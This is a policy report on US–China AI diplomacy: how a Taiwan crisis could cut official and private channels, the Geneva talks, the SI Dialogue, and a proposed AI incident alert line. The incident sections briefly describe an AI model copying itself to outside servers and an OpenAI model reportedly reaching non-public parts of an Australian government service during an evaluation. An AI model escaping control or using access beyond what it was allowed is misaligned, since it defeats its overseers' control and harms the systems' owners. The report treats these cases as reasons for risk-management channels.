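Chinese state-linked bodies can redirect money very quickly. On March 23, 2026, NeurIPS published a handbook that linked to a US government sanctions database, which implied that dozens of Chinese organisations could not take part. By March 26 the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a state-linked body, had condemned the conference for bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. StratNews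 Global's *China Science Body Boycotts Top AI Conference* reports that CAST stopped accepting applications for money to travel to NeurIPS and redirected applicants to conferences in China. The China Computer Federation, a professional body, joined the call for a boycott, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

NeurIPS apologised on March 27, explaining that a misunderstanding with its lawyers had led it to link to a much broader set of restrictions than it had to follow. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) quotes the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calling the original wording "pointless and self-destructive". Within four days, an American organiser had excluded people whom the law did not require it to exclude, and a Chinese funder had withdrawn its money, although neither government had announced a new restriction on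 the conference.

A foundation has similar reasons to be cautious. It earns nothing from a successful dialogue, but it could face a fine, a congressional inquiry or angry donors if one goes wrong. Its lawyers also know that nobody will punish them for refusing a grant. During a blockade, with American ships possibly in danger, many trustees would probably postpone a dialogue with a Chinese state university even if it were legal. Private funding could therefore stop in Stage 1, before any sanctions on the Chinese partner.

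In Stage 2 the US president could block payments to Chinese banks and institutions, and Beijing could forbid its own institutions from accepting American money. In Stage 3 almost no ordinary payments would pass between the two countries. But money is the easiest of the five supports to replace. A neutral government such as Switzerland's, or one rich donor outside both countries, could pay for a whole meeting, though neither could do much for participants who have lost permission to leave their country.

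### American sanctions and who would need a licence

The main American law here is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the president can block payments and freeze property in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest. The president can also confiscate some foreign property once the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked (U.S. Code, *Presidential authorities*). Violators face civil penalties of up to $250,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

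The same law protects much of what an AI dialogue does. The president can't use it to regulate ordinary travel expenses, most published information, or personal communication that transfers nothing of value. Even if Washington imposed full sanctions on Tsinghua University, an American scientist could still phone a colleague there and read the university's papers.

Sanctions rules protect new joint work less than finished material. *Exempt transactions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, is typical of American sanctions programmes. Its exemption for information does not cover material that is "not fully created", so a statement that American and Chinese scientists draft together might not be exempt. In 2004 the Treasury office that runs sanctions reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, which suggests it can relax such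 rules when scientists object.

Washington has also allowed conferences under embargoes much harsher than anything it now applies to China. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions related to conferences in third countries* lets Americans organise and attend meetings in third countries with Cuban participants. For Iran, the Code's *Importation and exportation of services related to conferences* allows services for conferences but excludes the Iranian government, and does not permit any release of technology or software to people who live in Iran. A similar rule for China might shut out state universities, depending on how it defined the government, and could make it risky to show Chinese colleagues a tool for testing dangerous models.

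A declared war would bring in a much stricter law, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. Private people would need a presidential licence to trade with an enemy, bring enemy citizens into or out of the country, or send messages to the enemy. The U.S. Code's *Suspension of provisions relating to ally of enemy* would let the president grant such licences to whole classes of people. But under the Act, a war begins only when Congress declares it, which Congress last did in 1942, so the United States could fight China for years under the milder rules.

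The table shows an American's probable legal position in each case if the Chinese partner were under full blocking sanctions, which few Chinese universities face today.

| Activity | Emergency sanctions | War declared by Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call or email, with no payment | No licence | Licence |
| Reading papers already published | No licence | Unclear; sending papers to China needs a licence |
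| Drafting a new paper or statement together | Probably a licence | Licence |
| Paying the Chinese partner | Licence | Licence |
| Bringing a Chinese delegate to the United States | No sanctions licence for ordinary travel, but a visa | Licence and a visa |

The US government writes the rules and can authorise its own diplomats, so the SI Dialogue and the AI incident channel need legal cover much less than talks run by a think tank do. Export controls can also restrict what unpublished technology people outside government share, even when the conversation itself is legal.

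### Chinese secrecy and counter-sanctions

Chinese participants have fewer written exemptions. LexisNexis' translation of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines state secrets as matters with "a vital bearing on national security and interests". Under rules in force since September 2024, every work unit with such material keeps its own list of secrets, and staff must report a suspected leak within 24 hours, according to Probe International's *China details expanded law on state secrets with focus on data security* (2024). Central authorities can also let lower bodies decide what is secret in urgent situations, as Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* explains.

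Suppose an engineer at a Chinese lab found that a model had copied itself to outside servers. In peacetime, the engineer might take some risk and discuss it with a foreign colleague. During a blockade, an official could classify the incident within hours, and that conversation could then be a crime. Sending the technical logs might also break the law, because Chinese companies need a government security review before they export "important data". The engineer would have to report the incident to superiors and hope that someone used the official communication line.

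Chinese counter-sanctions could cut off the organisations that run these channels. On August 5, 2026, China's commerce ministry barred everyone in China from transactions, cooperation and other activities with six American bodies, including the advocacy group Human Rights in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *MOFCOM Places the Responsible Business Alliance on China's Countermeasure List* (2026). If Beijing added a think tank or foundation to this countermeasure list, Chinese institutions could no longer legally work with it. China's new exit and entry regulation also provides for refusing entry to foreigners on such lists.

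A company in a third country can be caught between US sanctions and China's counter-sanctions rules. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) describes a Shanghai court that ordered a Singaporean shipping company to pay damages for refusing to deliver goods because of foreign sanctions. A hotel in Singapore might fear a similar lawsuit if it cancelled a sanctioned Chinese institute's booking, and US penalties if it honoured it, so many hotels would rather not accept such a booking.

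American participants would therefore keep some clear legal protection until Congress declared war, while Chinese participants already depend on officials' decisions. In Stage 1, legal cover would probably fail first on the Chinese side. Private scientists and engineers would be most affected, since Chinese officials attending the SI Dialogue have the state's approval to be there.

### Cables, satellites and monitored messages

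Ships have damaged undersea cables near Taiwan many times, and authorities have sometimes suspected sabotage. Taiwan Security Monitor (2025) reports that a Chinese-crewed ship, the Shunxin39, damaged the Trans-Pacific Express cable north of Taipei on January 3, 2025. That cable also links mainland China with the United States. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA, 2026) reports that in two other cases from 2025, a Togolese-flagged cargo ship and a Chinese fishing vessel cut cables to Taiwan's outlying islands. Both cases ended in criminal convictions, but the convictions don't show that Beijing ordered the damage.

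Most cable breaks have ordinary causes. The ministry counts seven or eight incidents a year within 24 nautical miles of Taiwan, and anchors cause a little over a third of them. The biggest recent loss came at the end of 2025, when an earthquake off eastern Taiwan disrupted six major international cables in quick succession. Operators rerouted the traffic, and MODA expected repairs in January or February 2026 if sea conditions were suitable.

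Taiwan had 15 international and 10 domestic cables at the end of February 2026. They come ashore at only about eight landing stations, near New Taipei City and Kaohsiung, according to Hsu (2026), so an attacker has few places to strike. The outlying islands have backup microwave links. When cables to the Matsu islands failed in January 2025, the microwave system could carry 12.6 gigabits a second, more than the normal peak demand of 9, DigiTimes reported. Taiwan used microwave again in April 2026, after a cable to Dongyin in the Matsu islands broke. But microwave is only useful over short distances, so Taiwan would need its surviving cables and satellites to reach the rest of the world.

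Damage to Taiwan's cables would matter more to Taipei than to the channels in this report. Beijing and Washington can reach each other without going through Taiwan, using other Pacific cables, overland cables from China to Europe, and satellites. A phone call or a short text uses a tiny fraction of one cable's capacity. Cutting every route between the two countries would take deliberate attacks over a huge area, and probably attacks on satellites as well. In Stage 1 the damage would hardly affect contact between the capitals, and in Stage 2 it would probably make calls slower and less reliable but still possible. In Stage 3 repair ships could not safely enter the war zone, so breaks that take weeks to mend today might last until the fighting stopped. Governments can build hardened emergency lines, but private experts can't use them.

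Private participants depend on ordinary apps, and government restrictions threaten these apps more than physical damage does. China blocks Gmail, WhatsApp and Signal, so many exchanges run on WeChat, a Chinese app that the authorities can monitor. In 2020 Trump tried to ban WeChat in the United States under the same emergency law that exempts personal communication, but a federal court stopped him on free speech grounds. In a war, Beijing could block the remaining foreign services within hours, and Washington would have a stronger security argument for a WeChat ban than it had in 2020.

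Email would probably outlast most messaging apps. It is slow and easy to intercept, but a scientist who only wants to warn a colleague that a published model is dangerous doesn't need secrecy. The colleague's fear of replying may be a bigger obstacle.

### The supports at each stage

In the table, "documented" means a recorded event or a written rule, and everything else is inferred.

| Support | Stage 1: pressure without shooting | Stage 2: limited fighting | Stage 3: sustained war |
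|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Documented: Beijing has suspended officials' meetings over lesser disputes. Inferred: it would do so again early in a blockade. | Inferred: both governments keep only contacts that help to control the fighting. | Inferred: permission is rare and case by case. |
| Travel | Documented: some Chinese AI staff already need exit approval. Inferred: approvals and visas dwindle, but some third-country meetings continue. | Documented: aviation policies contain the five-powers clause. Inferred: direct flights stop, and flights elsewhere may stop briefly. | Documented: wartime enemies exchanged civilians through a neutral port in 1942. Inferred: only negotiated trips of this kind remain. |
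| Money | Documented: CAST withdrew conference funding within days in March 2026. Inferred: private foundations hesitate before any law requires it. | Documented: the US president can block payments. Inferred: each side pays its own costs or a neutral party pays. | Inferred: only governments and neutral funders pay. |
| Legal cover | Documented: American law exempts calls, most published information and ordinary travel; Chinese law gives officials wide discretion. Inferred: Chinese participants lose cover first. | Documented: the US president can confiscate some foreign property during hostilities. Inferred: joint work needs licences that arrive late. | Documented: if Congress declares war, private messages to China need a licence. Inferred: most private contact stops even without a declaration. |
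| Working line | Documented: cables near Taiwan break several times a year and operators reroute traffic. Inferred: Washington and Beijing can still talk easily. | Inferred: calls are less reliable, and more apps are blocked or monitored. | Inferred: cables stay broken, while satellites and overland routes carry some messages. |

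## Government talks on AI, from Geneva in 2024 to the Super Intelligence Dialogue

The US and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Both said afterwards that they wanted to continue, but more than two years passed before officials formally discussed the subject again. There was no war in that time, and neither government announced that it was pulling out. The Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, which replaced the Geneva talks, came out of meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026. So far its leading figures have been officials who work mainly on trade.

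### Seven hours in Geneva

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Officials took six months to arrange the first session, at which about nine people from each side talked for seven hours. The American side had promised no concrete results. The meeting produced no joint statement, shared project or new rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Washington called the talks "candid and constructive" and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive".

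The National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American delegation, which included officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission and the internet regulator. From the makeup of the delegations, Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the relationship, as climate talks had once done, and that Washington wanted a narrower channel for managing risk.

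The delegations also wanted to discuss different things. The Americans raised extreme risks, meaning very large-scale harm from the most capable systems, and complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American export controls, which limit the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy. US officials had said beforehand that their technology policies were not up for negotiation, so the talks could not resolve that objection. The Americans could reasonably see it as a way of changing the subject, but the Chinese also had reason to wonder why they should discuss AI safety with a government that was trying to slow their country's progress in AI.

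The Geneva talks lasted only one day, while participants in the old nuclear dialogue needed years to agree on basic vocabulary. A newsletter article, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits Geneva with leading to the two presidents' statement on nuclear weapons that November. That may be right, but Biden and Xi could perhaps have agreed on that one sentence without the talks.

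### Two years without a second round

When Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing in August 2024, the two governments agreed to hold a second round of talks at an appropriate time, but they had not done so when Biden left office in January 2025. Many people then expected the Trump administration to restart the talks, but Geopolitechs describes the administration as lukewarm. The two governments' dealings on AI were mostly about chips and computing power.

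There are several plausible explanations, and it is hard to say which mattered most. When Beijing agreed to another round on AI, the American presidential election was ten weeks away. The American officials who had been to Geneva soon lost their posts, and their successors cared more about winning an AI race than about discussing AI's dangers with China. The Geneva talks had also produced nothing that anyone would miss. Taiwan does not seem to have been the cause, since Beijing agreed to the new round only a month after it had suspended the nuclear arms-control talks over arms sales to the island.

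At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving official AI talks. A month later, at the Munich Security Conference, former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

The next official discussion took place in New York, just over 28 months after Geneva. Of the suspensions described earlier that have a known end, only the one after Tiananmen lasted longer. Yet nobody had suspended the AI talks. Both governments had formally agreed to meet and could easily pay for a day in Switzerland, and flights and phone lines were working. This gap was closest to a lapse, although the participants could have met in person at any time. Holding another meeting also required somebody in each capital to want it enough to arrange it.

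A young official dialogue can therefore disappear through ordinary politics, without a crisis. It can also take years to come back.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, and the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House made no formal announcement at first. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to propose them when the two countries were competing. Treasury Secretary Bessent sounded keener, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists.

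Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with unusually strong hacking abilities, was probably one reason for the change in attitude. Bessent called it a "step function jump" and expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. Scholars at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, cited Mythos as an example when arguing that AI's risks had become a global issue. A model that can break into computer networks is a more direct concern for both governments than the extreme risks discussed in 2024, which could still sound theoretical.

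Bessent thought talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to start. In a statement on September 16, he said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" and ways of "avoiding bifurcation of our two systems" (quoted in Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). He expected the talks to cover both closed models, which a company runs on its own servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. At the same time, the Trump administration and China's foreign ministry were both rejecting calls from AI companies to slow development, and the ministry warned against "fear-mongering".

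Four days later Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan. AI was one of several subjects. The most urgent was a trade truce due to expire on November 10, as Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) explains, and Washington was also pressing Beijing over supplies of rare-earth magnets. The body of China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its last sentence. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

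Xi then came to Washington, and on September 25 the White House published the fact sheet that created the SI Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump had often described beating China as the main thing in AI. Around the time of the summit, he still said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

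Beijing endorsed the dialogue but also wanted a larger forum. On September 28 foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to the United States and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*, 2026).

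Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He hoped the two sides would share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of them. The Straits Times reported that he also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

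Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for better coordination on AI safety risks and said the technology should always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump opposed global rules, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They nevertheless reached the understanding on human involvement in military decisions that Bessent described the next day.

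### Whether the SI Dialogue has met

By Beijing's count the two governments have held one session. Under the name SI Dialogue they may not have held any.

On September 24 a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, He Yadong, said the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" in New York, as part of the eighth round of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). He presumably meant the first within the trade talks, since the Geneva talks had taken place two years earlier. The summit texts also imply that an exchange had already happened, and New York is the only candidate. The United States promised in its text that "the next exchange" would occur by November 2026, and China promised in its own that it would occur in November, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

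As of early December, there appears to be no public account of the exchange due in November. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as upcoming, and the Chinese readout from Shenzhen mentions no separate session. By contrast, the new US–China Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on November 13, and China's commerce ministry announced it within a week.

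The governments may regard the Shenzhen summit as the exchange, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. Officials could also have met without announcing it. If they missed the date, that would be a small slip, but the Geneva talks lost their second round in much the same way.

In practice, Bessent leads the talks for the United States. A senior administration official told Curi and Caputo that Bessent and Greer are "the point guys on China", which explains his role by his work on China rather than on AI. He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation in New York. China's foreign ministry, which ran the Geneva talks, still speaks publicly for the dialogue, so it could take charge of later sessions. A cabinet secretary and a vice-premier can settle things that the officials in Geneva in 2024 could only report home, but they have much less time for AI.

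No joint agenda is public. The table lists the subjects officials have named in Geneva or since, with the most likely difficulty for each. The difficulties are partly inferred.

| Subject | Who has raised it | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Bessent, November 2026 | Good tests reveal what a model can do and where it is weak |
| Human control of AI | Both governments | Easy to endorse and very hard to check |
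| Keeping powerful models from non-state actors | Bessent, May 2026 | Anyone can download an open-weight model, and Chinese companies release many |
| Warnings about serious incidents | Both governments, September 2026 | Neither has said publicly what counts as serious |
| Global rules, with the UN as main channel | China, throughout | Trump rejects global regulation |
| US export controls on chips | China, in Geneva | Washington has treated them as a security matter |

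### Where the dialogue could break

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that as long as the two of them were in charge they were "never going to have a problem". Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports the line as a sign of warmth, but the SI Dialogue's dependence on the two presidents is also a weakness. Nearly every step forward in 2026 happened at a meeting between them or in the days before one, because a summit gives officials a deadline. If China had carried out its threat to cancel Xi's September visit, the two governments would probably not have announced a dialogue that month.

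Trump's term ends in January 2029. The next president could let the SI Dialogue lapse, as the Trump administration at first did with the Geneva talks. He or she might be tempted to because the dialogue is associated with Trump, including by its name. It could lose momentum sooner if Bessent left the Treasury.

Trade is another weak point. The September talks extended the truce by only two months, to January 10, 2027. According to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), American officials complained that China was behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion in farm goods and was delivering too few rare earths. If the truce collapsed, Bessent and He Lifeng would have to spend their meetings on tariffs. Even while the truce holds, AI is the harder subject. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was relatively easy to advance compared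 with AI and chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy.

The link with trade could also protect the dialogue. Beijing did not cut off trade talks in the crisis of August 2022, so an AI dialogue within those talks might have survived, while one run by the foreign ministry might not have. The trade consultations have also reached their eighth round, so both governments have staff who know how to set up the next one.

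This protection would be much weaker in a blockade of Taiwan. The US Treasury administers American financial sanctions, so Bessent, who leads the AI talks for the US, would also be in charge of any sanctions on Chinese banks. He Lifeng and Bessent might well keep talking, because each would want to know how far the other side would go. But they would be talking about banks, oil and shipping, and the SI Dialogue could effectively stop.

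Beijing might also stop the dialogue because it associates the talks with good relations. Guo called AI talks "integral" to the "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", Beijing's phrase for its current understanding with Trump. If talks are part of a friendly relationship, Beijing would find it hard to explain to the Chinese public why they should continue in an unfriendly one. Climate talks had a similar role, and Beijing suspended them in 2022. In its readout from Shenzhen, Xinhua followed Xi's remarks on AI immediately with a statement that Washington should "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to the relationship.

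Chip controls have damaged the talks less in 2026 than Geneva might have suggested. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) describes new chip restrictions before the summit, as well as the resignation of Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, over an affair with an alleged Chinese spy. Xi and Trump met anyway, and Xi still asked for closer coordination on AI safety. Beijing will evidently tolerate some friction over chips when the rest of the relationship is going well. It would probably be less willing to tolerate the much harsher controls that Washington might impose in Stage 1.

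Of the five supports, the SI Dialogue depends almost entirely on permission. Travel, money, legal cover and a working line hardly limit it. Officials can fly on government aircraft or meet by video, as the Board of Trade did. Either government could withdraw permission in an afternoon. Beijing has done so more often, but in a blockade Washington might well act first, because a president sending warships towards Taiwan would find it awkward to explain why the Treasury secretary was discussing AI with a Chinese vice-premier.

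### Whether official talks are worth having

Some people in Washington would not mind losing the dialogue, because they fear that Beijing will offer promises about safety and ask for advanced chips in return. That would be a bad trade for the United States, since chips are useful immediately and hard to take back, while promises about testing or human control are hard to check. The fear has some basis, as China did raise chip controls in Geneva.

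Supporters of the talks can answer that Geneva led to no such bargain over chip controls. The Biden administration listened to China's complaint about the controls, then tightened them again in December 2024. The US can also loosen them without safety talks. In December 2025, when the two governments had no official AI dialogue, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

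But Geneva is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the Americans there worked on security and technology and did not negotiate tariffs or soybeans. Bessent and Greer handle both AI and trade with the same Chinese counterparts, so a concession on chips could more easily become part of a broader deal. The risk comes more from combining AI talks with trade talks than from discussing AI safety. Washington could reduce it by giving the technical sessions to officials with no authority over trade, though they would have less access than Bessent does.

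Sceptics also worry that the talks would give Beijing leverage, as military contacts have. So far AI talks have given it very little, since Washington went more than two years without them and showed few signs of minding. That could change if the dialogue becomes useful, because American officials who had come to rely on Chinese warnings about dangerous models would make more concessions to keep receiving them.

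*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) argues for the talks mainly on the grounds that Washington would learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The former officials who make this case appeal to American self-interest, and their argument doesn't depend on trusting Beijing. Even an evasive answer can be informative if the person asking knows the subject well.

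Both sides would learn from the talks, and a sceptic would say that the United States has more to lose because its models are ahead. A detailed account of how American testers look for dangerous abilities could help a Chinese developer build them or hide them. Supporters could reply that American companies already publish much about their tests, and that officials can decide what to leave out. The bigger doubt is whether the Chinese officials in the room would know much. In Geneva the lead department was one that deals with North America, and a vice-premier for the economy is unlikely to know the latest findings of a laboratory in Hangzhou.

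Chinese experts also have reservations about testing. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports an exchange of evaluation methods and incident reports if it is mutual, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessments that the United States designs alone. Chinese officials could easily interpret an American offer to share best practices as an attempt to do that.

Shared cyber risk seems to be the strongest reason for both countries to talk. A criminal group with a very capable model could attack a Chinese hospital as easily as an American one. Xiao Qian of CISS, a centre at Tsinghua, cites the spread of attack capabilities to non-state actors and also warns that one side could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. She thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and recommends narrow subjects, such as common terms, joint or parallel exercises, and exchanges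 on how to evaluate safety.

Sceptics can also fairly object that keeping powerful models away from criminals depends partly on what China does about open-weight models, and Beijing has little reason to restrict something its companies do well. Cai has already cautioned against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models as a security matter. The two governments could therefore agree about the danger and still do nothing about its most likely source. Supporters would say this is a reason to raise the issue early, before a Chinese open-weight model matches the hacking abilities that led Washington to restart the talks.

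The analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) also saw a shared risk, with competition overshadowing any attempt to address it. On the evidence so far, narrow talks about accidents and criminals look worth the small effort of holding them, provided chips are not part of the bargain. Neither camp has much of a record to cite, because apart from the presidents' own conversations, the two governments are publicly known to have discussed the dangers of AI only for seven hours in Geneva and part of a Sunday in New York.

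## Alert lines for AI incidents and military emergencies

The AI incident channel is meant for AI emergencies that can happen at any time, unlike the SI Dialogue, which officials can arrange months ahead. But the two governments' summit statements in September gave the channel only one sentence each.

### What the governments have agreed

The White House announced that the two countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council published almost the same sentence with "AI" in place of "SI", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

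The American proposal behind it was a little more specific and covered only incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent described it as a channel for communication, nothing like a treaty, and that Greer said chip export controls were excluded. The national security limit does not appear in either government's sentence. The two sides may have dropped it, or they may not have tried to define anything yet.

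In November Bessent added that either government should be able to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, EconoTimes reports. Under this proposal, it isn't obvious which government would have to notify the other if criminals in a third country ran a Chinese open-weight model on rented American servers.

Neither government has said publicly who would answer, what a warning must contain or what the recipient should do next. There is also no public sign that the channel is operating. In a November 10 speech, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen summit nine days later doesn't mention it.

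A recent accident shows why the definition matters. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the server had belonged to China's health ministry, an official could have argued either way about whether Washington had to call Beijing, and the company's lawyers would probably have argued that it didn't. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

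In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed on a similar hotline for cybercrime cases that lower officials could not settle. Ministers last held the accompanying dialogue in 2017, under a new name, and the hotline dropped out of public view. The AI channel could fade in the same way without anyone cancelling it.

### How a warning would travel

The fullest published design is in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They published their provisional recommendations after the May 2026 summit, before the governments had agreed to any channel.

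They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually declines, don't count, and the Australian case probably wouldn't either.

Karson and Koh name the offices and the rules but don't spell out every step, so part of this sequence is inferred. A warning from Washington would go roughly like this:

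1. An American company discovers that it has lost control of a model, or that someone has stolen one. It tells the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main point of contact with the leading developers.
2. CAISI's specialists check that the event is urgent and that it is a shared risk, such as a malfunction, a theft by a third party or misuse by criminals. If a government is clearly behind it, the case goes to other channels.
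3. The State Department sends Beijing a notification on a standard form. It contains technical facts and does not say who is to blame.
4. China's foreign ministry receives the form and passes it to specialists at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator. In another version, the regulator receives it directly.
5. The specialists ask questions and send back what they know. The scheme is voluntary, so Beijing doesn't have to reply.

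The State Department is a sensible choice because it already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms-control notifications with Moscow. But nothing public suggests that the governments have adopted this division of labour, and Treasury Secretary Bessent has done most of the talking about the channel.

The first step, reporting an AI incident at home, may be the weakest. Karson and Koh concede that neither country has a well-developed system for it. A company that has just lost control of a model also has a reason to spend a few hours trying to fix the problem before telling anyone. The form could then arrive after the Chinese victim had noticed the break-in, and it would look more like an excuse than a warning.

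Karson and Koh want civilian agencies to run the line because they think political crises are more likely to disrupt military institutions than civilian ones. The events of August 2022 only partly support this, because Beijing suspended civilian climate talks as well as military talks, though it resumed the climate talks much sooner. A civilian host might therefore shorten a suspension but not prevent it.

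Their advice to use the line regularly for non-emergency exchanges, so that both sides stay in practice, seems more useful. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow have long sent each other test messages every hour. If an AI line worked the same way, both sides would know within an hour that it had stopped, and neither government could stop answering without the other noticing. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted by EconoTimes, similarly suggests that cooperation could start with sharing limited, nonsensitive technical information.

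Beijing might demand something in return for joining, as it has with earlier mechanisms, but Karson and Koh argue that this is less likely if both governments fear the same accidents. They cite China's 2025 emergency response plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi's recent mention of "technological loss of control". Beijing agreed to the AI channel within a week of Bessent's proposal, apparently without getting chip controls onto the agenda. That is mildly encouraging, although agreeing to one sentence required very little of Beijing.

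### The military and leaders' lines

Until the AI channel works, an urgent warning would have to go through embassies or contacts the governments set up for other purposes.

| Contact | Since | Purpose | Use in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' line (the Beijing–Washington hotline) | 1998 | Calls between the presidents | Reaches the top, if the other president agrees to talk |
| Defense Telephone Link | 2008 | Calls between the two defence ministries | Secure, but requires 48 hours' notice |
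| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | 1998 | Regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air | None; officers discuss incidents afterwards |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Mid-2000s | Meetings of mid-ranking defence policy officials | None, though the participants get to know each other |
| Theatre commanders' calls | 2024 | Talks between the senior commanders in the region | Could be quick, if their superiors allow it |

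Only the first two are lines in the ordinary sense. Karson and Koh report that the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice, which makes it more a way of arranging a conversation than of raising an alarm. Both sides could presumably waive the notice in an emergency, but an officer who wants to avoid a call can insist on the notice.

In the first call between US and Chinese theatre commanders, in September 2024, Admiral Samuel Paparo of the US Indo-Pacific Command spoke to General Wu Yanan of China's Southern Theatre Command, which covers the South China Sea. The call did not include the commander of the Eastern Theatre Command, which would mainly be responsible for a blockade of Taiwan.

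China's summit statement gave few details about the crisis communication memorandum that the two militaries had promised to sign, as the Associated Press noted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two militaries already have memoranda from 2014 on advance notice of major military activities and on safe behaviour when ships and aircraft meet, as well as a 2015 annex on crisis communications. The balloon crisis came eight years after that annex, so another memorandum may not change much.

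According to Newsroom America, the crisis communication working group that met in November is led by Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, a deputy bureau director in the PLA's office for international cooperation. They can draft procedures, but they are too junior to promise that a minister will pick up the phone. The Pentagon calls the meetings annual. China's defence ministry counted the November meeting as the fourth, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). A group with almost the same name first met in October 2020, so if it is the same group, it has missed some years.

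Washington may be holding up the memorandum more than Beijing is. In mid-November the South China Morning Post reported that disagreements within the US administration were slowing the negotiations, according to a summary in the Russian magazine Profil. The two sides were trying to finish before the Shenzhen summit. Xinhua's account of the summit doesn't mention the memorandum, and neither government appears to have announced a signing since.

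### Where an emergency call can fail

Suppose an American destroyer and a Chinese frigate collide near Taiwan and sailors die. The US defense secretary wants to tell Beijing that it was an accident and that no attack will follow. For the message to help, someone in Beijing has to answer the call, believe the caller and have the authority to act.

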